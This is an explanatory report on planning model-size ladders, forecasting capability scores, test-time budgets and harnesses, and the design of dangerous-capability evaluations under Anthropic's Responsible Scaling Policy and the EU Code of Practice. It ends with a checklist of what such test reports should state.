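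Lourie and colleagues assume in their worked example that a run's compute is proportional to the model's parameter count, but in their case study it grows with the square of that count. When each size is four times the one below it, the largest size in the example gets 0.79 times as many runs as the next size down under the first assumption, and half as many under the second. A developer should therefore calculate the compute for each run from its actual parameters and tokens. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure, so these numbers are a starting point.

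### A plan on a fixed budget

Suppose the developer sets aside 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for small models, which is 2% of the compute for the planned 100-billion-parameter model. Every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | FLOP per run | Runs | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 256 | 1% |
| 300 million | 1.1 × 10^19 | 64 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 16 | 8% |
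| 3 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 | 18% |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 | 50% |
| Reserve | – | – | 20% |

This plan gives the smallest sizes many more runs than the formula recommends, because the formula minimises the error of one loss forecast and the developer also wants to know whether benchmark scores fall into clusters. The 320 runs at the two smallest sizes use about 4% of the budget in total. Most of them should vary the learning rate and other settings, and the last ten at each size should repeat the best settings with new seeds. At 1 billion parameters, 12 runs could vary the settings and 4 could repeat the best ones with new seeds. At 3 billion, the developer can start from the settings that worked at smaller sizes and try only small changes.

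Before training the 10-billion-parameter model, the developer fits the trend on the models with up to 1 billion parameters and writes down a forecast for its loss and for each test score. The later steps follow from the result:

- If the loss forecast is off by more than 1%, the developer looks for a fault in the recipe or tuning and spends the reserve on more runs at 3 billion parameters. An error of 1% is about an eighth of the improvement expected between 10 and 100 billion.
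- If the loss forecast holds and a test's scores are above the floor at three or more sizes and close to the forecast, the developer refits with all five sizes and predicts the large model's score, with a range.
- If only the 10-billion-parameter model beats chance on a test, there is no trend yet. The reserve covers one run at 5 billion parameters, which would show whether the score rises gradually between 3 and 10 billion.
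- If every model stays at the floor, even with a continuous metric and after fine-tuning, the developer makes no forecast for that test. A model with 30 billion parameters would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the large run, and is worth training only if its result could change the decision.

The developer can also stop early when choosing between recipes. If one recipe leads by several standard errors at both 1 and 3 billion parameters, and its lead doesn't shrink, the 10-billion-parameter run would add little information.

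The large training run also provides evidence. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* found that the first third or so of a run was generally enough to estimate the model's final loss. Checkpoints become useful for benchmark scores even earlier. By the earlier loss formula, the 100-billion-parameter model would match the 10-billion one's final loss after training on about 3% of its text. A real checkpoint would probably take somewhat longer, because the formula describes finished runs, in which the learning rate has already come down. But for most of its training, the large model will still have a lower loss than any model the developer has tested. The tests to repeat during the run are therefore those on which every model in the ladder scored at the floor.

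### Tokens, attempts, tools and harnesses

Training compute is not the only scale on which a score can stay at the floor and then rise. A model's result also depends on its test-time budget: how many tokens it may write, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use, and the harness that connects it to the task. Suppose two models succeed on each attempt with probability 0.5% and 5%, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is then:

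| Attempts | 0.5% per attempt | 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The first model seems unable to do the task when given one attempt, but it nearly always succeeds at least once in a thousand. This matters more when the user can recognise a success automatically, for example by running a program and checking its output, than when someone has to read a thousand answers to find the right one. On a real test, the curve usually rises more slowly than in the table, because questions differ in difficulty and extra attempts don't help on those where the model's success rate is zero.

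A token limit can create a threshold even for a model that would always succeed without one. If a problem takes 30,000 tokens of written reasoning, a model that has to stop at 10,000 will fail it every time. Evaluators can check for this by running the same questions with different limits, such as 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens. If the score is still rising between the last two, the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

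The harness, meaning the software around the model, can matter just as much. A model solving long puzzles might score 60% if its harness deletes the oldest moves whenever the text gets too long. With a harness that replaces those moves with a summary, the same model might score 95% with no extra training.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A single standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but a developer who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all should use the best harness available. For a model ladder, the developer should test every size under one common setting, so that the trend reflects size, and then also test the largest model under its best setting. If the small models get one attempt and the large one gets a hundred, the scores will jump for a reason unrelated to size.

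Generous test-time budgets use little compute compared with training another model. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, ignoring the extra compute for long contexts. For the 10-billion-parameter model, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 questions, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the model's training compute. With a million tokens per attempt, the share rises to about 17%, so for long tasks the developer has to choose between more attempts and longer ones.

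### Safety tests and the cost of a miss

A developer who picks the slightly worse of two training mixtures loses some performance. But if a safety test gives a false negative, failing to detect that a model can help someone carry out a serious attack, the developer may release the model without adequate safeguards. Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore requires more evidence than choosing a training mixture.

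Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a large new model has a dangerous ability, and that missing it would be 100 times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards. They should then apply the safeguards unless the chance falls below about 1%. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model fail a test lowers the chance that far only if a model with the ability would fail at most 9% of the time. Now suppose they test a small model instead, and it would fail 80% of the time even if the large model had the ability. Seeing it fail lowers the chance only to about 8%.

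AI companies have dealt with this partly by setting intervals between full assessments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. The policy defined that as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as additional computation, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. The second condition covered improvements that a compute interval would miss, such as better tools for an existing model. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, though the official in charge could order it.

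With fourfold steps from the 10-billion-parameter model, the developer in the running example would test at about 4%, 16% and 64% of the large training run and again at the end. Most forecasts in this field span larger steps, but a score can still change a great deal within two fourfold steps. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% over a 14-fold increase in compute, so fourfold steps would have allowed only one test between those two models.

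Anthropic also built in a margin by testing for an easier ability than the one it feared. To rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company thought it was enough to show that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. The reasoning is that a model would pass the easier test first, which leaves time to prepare. That is likely but not certain, because Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes acquired a combined skill before one of its components. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

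The policy has since changed. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic explains that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on its models, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed in version 3 of the policy to publish one every three to six months.

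An argument can include evidence that a fixed rule leaves out, such as a continuous metric that has started to rise while the score is still zero. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company tested at every fourfold increase than whether its argument was good enough. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that third parties judge such arguments.

The EU's approach combines tests during training with a full assessment before release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer's planned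 model would use about an eighth of that.

Companies that sign the Code agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves and have to justify them. The points can be based on, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access or inference compute (the compute a model uses when it runs). A company may therefore have to retest a model that gets more inference compute or new tools, even if it hasn't retrained the model. The lighter tests can lead to a full assessment, and the company has to do one before release in any case.

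The light tests could miss abilities with thresholds because the Code exempts them from its standards for elicitation. A checkpoint could score at the floor merely because nobody prompted it well. In full assessments, by contrast, evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, as well as the tools and harness that its users are likely to have. They also need enough compute for long runs and repeats, and enough time. The European Commission considers 20 business days appropriate in most cases.

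Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This requires forecasting a level of ability, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier when current models score at the floor. The Code allows companies to give ranges or probability distributions instead of single dates, and a wide range would accurately reflect the uncertainty in these cases.

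### From large models to smaller ones

Companies often release several sizes of a model together, and testing each one fully is expensive. Predicting what smaller models can do from tests of a larger one is usually safer than the reverse. When the models are trained with the same recipe, the larger one has lower loss and can generally do whatever the smaller ones can. If it fails a dangerous task after strong elicitation, the smaller ones will probably fail too, because they are also below any threshold the larger model hasn't reached.

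The EU Code allows a version of this inference. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-related abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The company must know the reference model well, and that model normally needs a full assessment of its own, though models released before the Code also qualify. A new model that meets the conditions doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators.

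Benchmark scores support this comparison only if a real difference between the two models would show up in them. When both models score zero, the second condition holds whatever their relative abilities. When scores are above zero, noise can still hide a difference. With 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the models' errors are independent, so equal scores are compatible with the new model being nearly 4 points better. The Code calls for companies to allow for such errors with a wide safety margin, but doesn't specify how wide.

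The inference can also fail for reasons unrelated to noise:

- A model with fewer parameters may have more training. By the earlier loss formula, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 2.10, against 2.13 for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.
- Later training can differ. A company may fine-tune a small model on computer code or biology until it beats its larger sibling in that field.
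- On tasks with inverse scaling, such as NeQA, a smaller model can do better than a larger one.
- Safeguards may be weaker. A small model that knows less may still refuse fewer harmful requests.
- Small models are cheaper to run. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5% and 5%, ten attempts by the weaker model succeed about as often as one attempt by the stronger. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the two models are equally useful for the same money.

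A developer can check most of these from its own records by comparing losses, training data and safeguards, but inverse scaling requires running the test on both models. A sensible policy is to assess the strongest model fully, run the light tests on every smaller one, and assess a smaller model fully if it scores higher on anything related to the risk or differs in its later training.

### What to report

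Readers can judge an inference from one model size to another only if they know how the developer obtained the results. A report on such tests should state:

- the parameters, training tokens and FLOP of every model tested, and the recipe they share
- the number of seeds and of tuning runs at each size
- the metric, the answer format and the chance level
- the number of questions and of attempts at each, with the uncertainty of each score
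- the elicitation: prompts, fine-tuning, tools, harness and token limit
- which model the developer held out, and the forecast written down before testing it
- for a negative result, the highest success rate that fits the data and the largest scale and test-time budget to which the result applies
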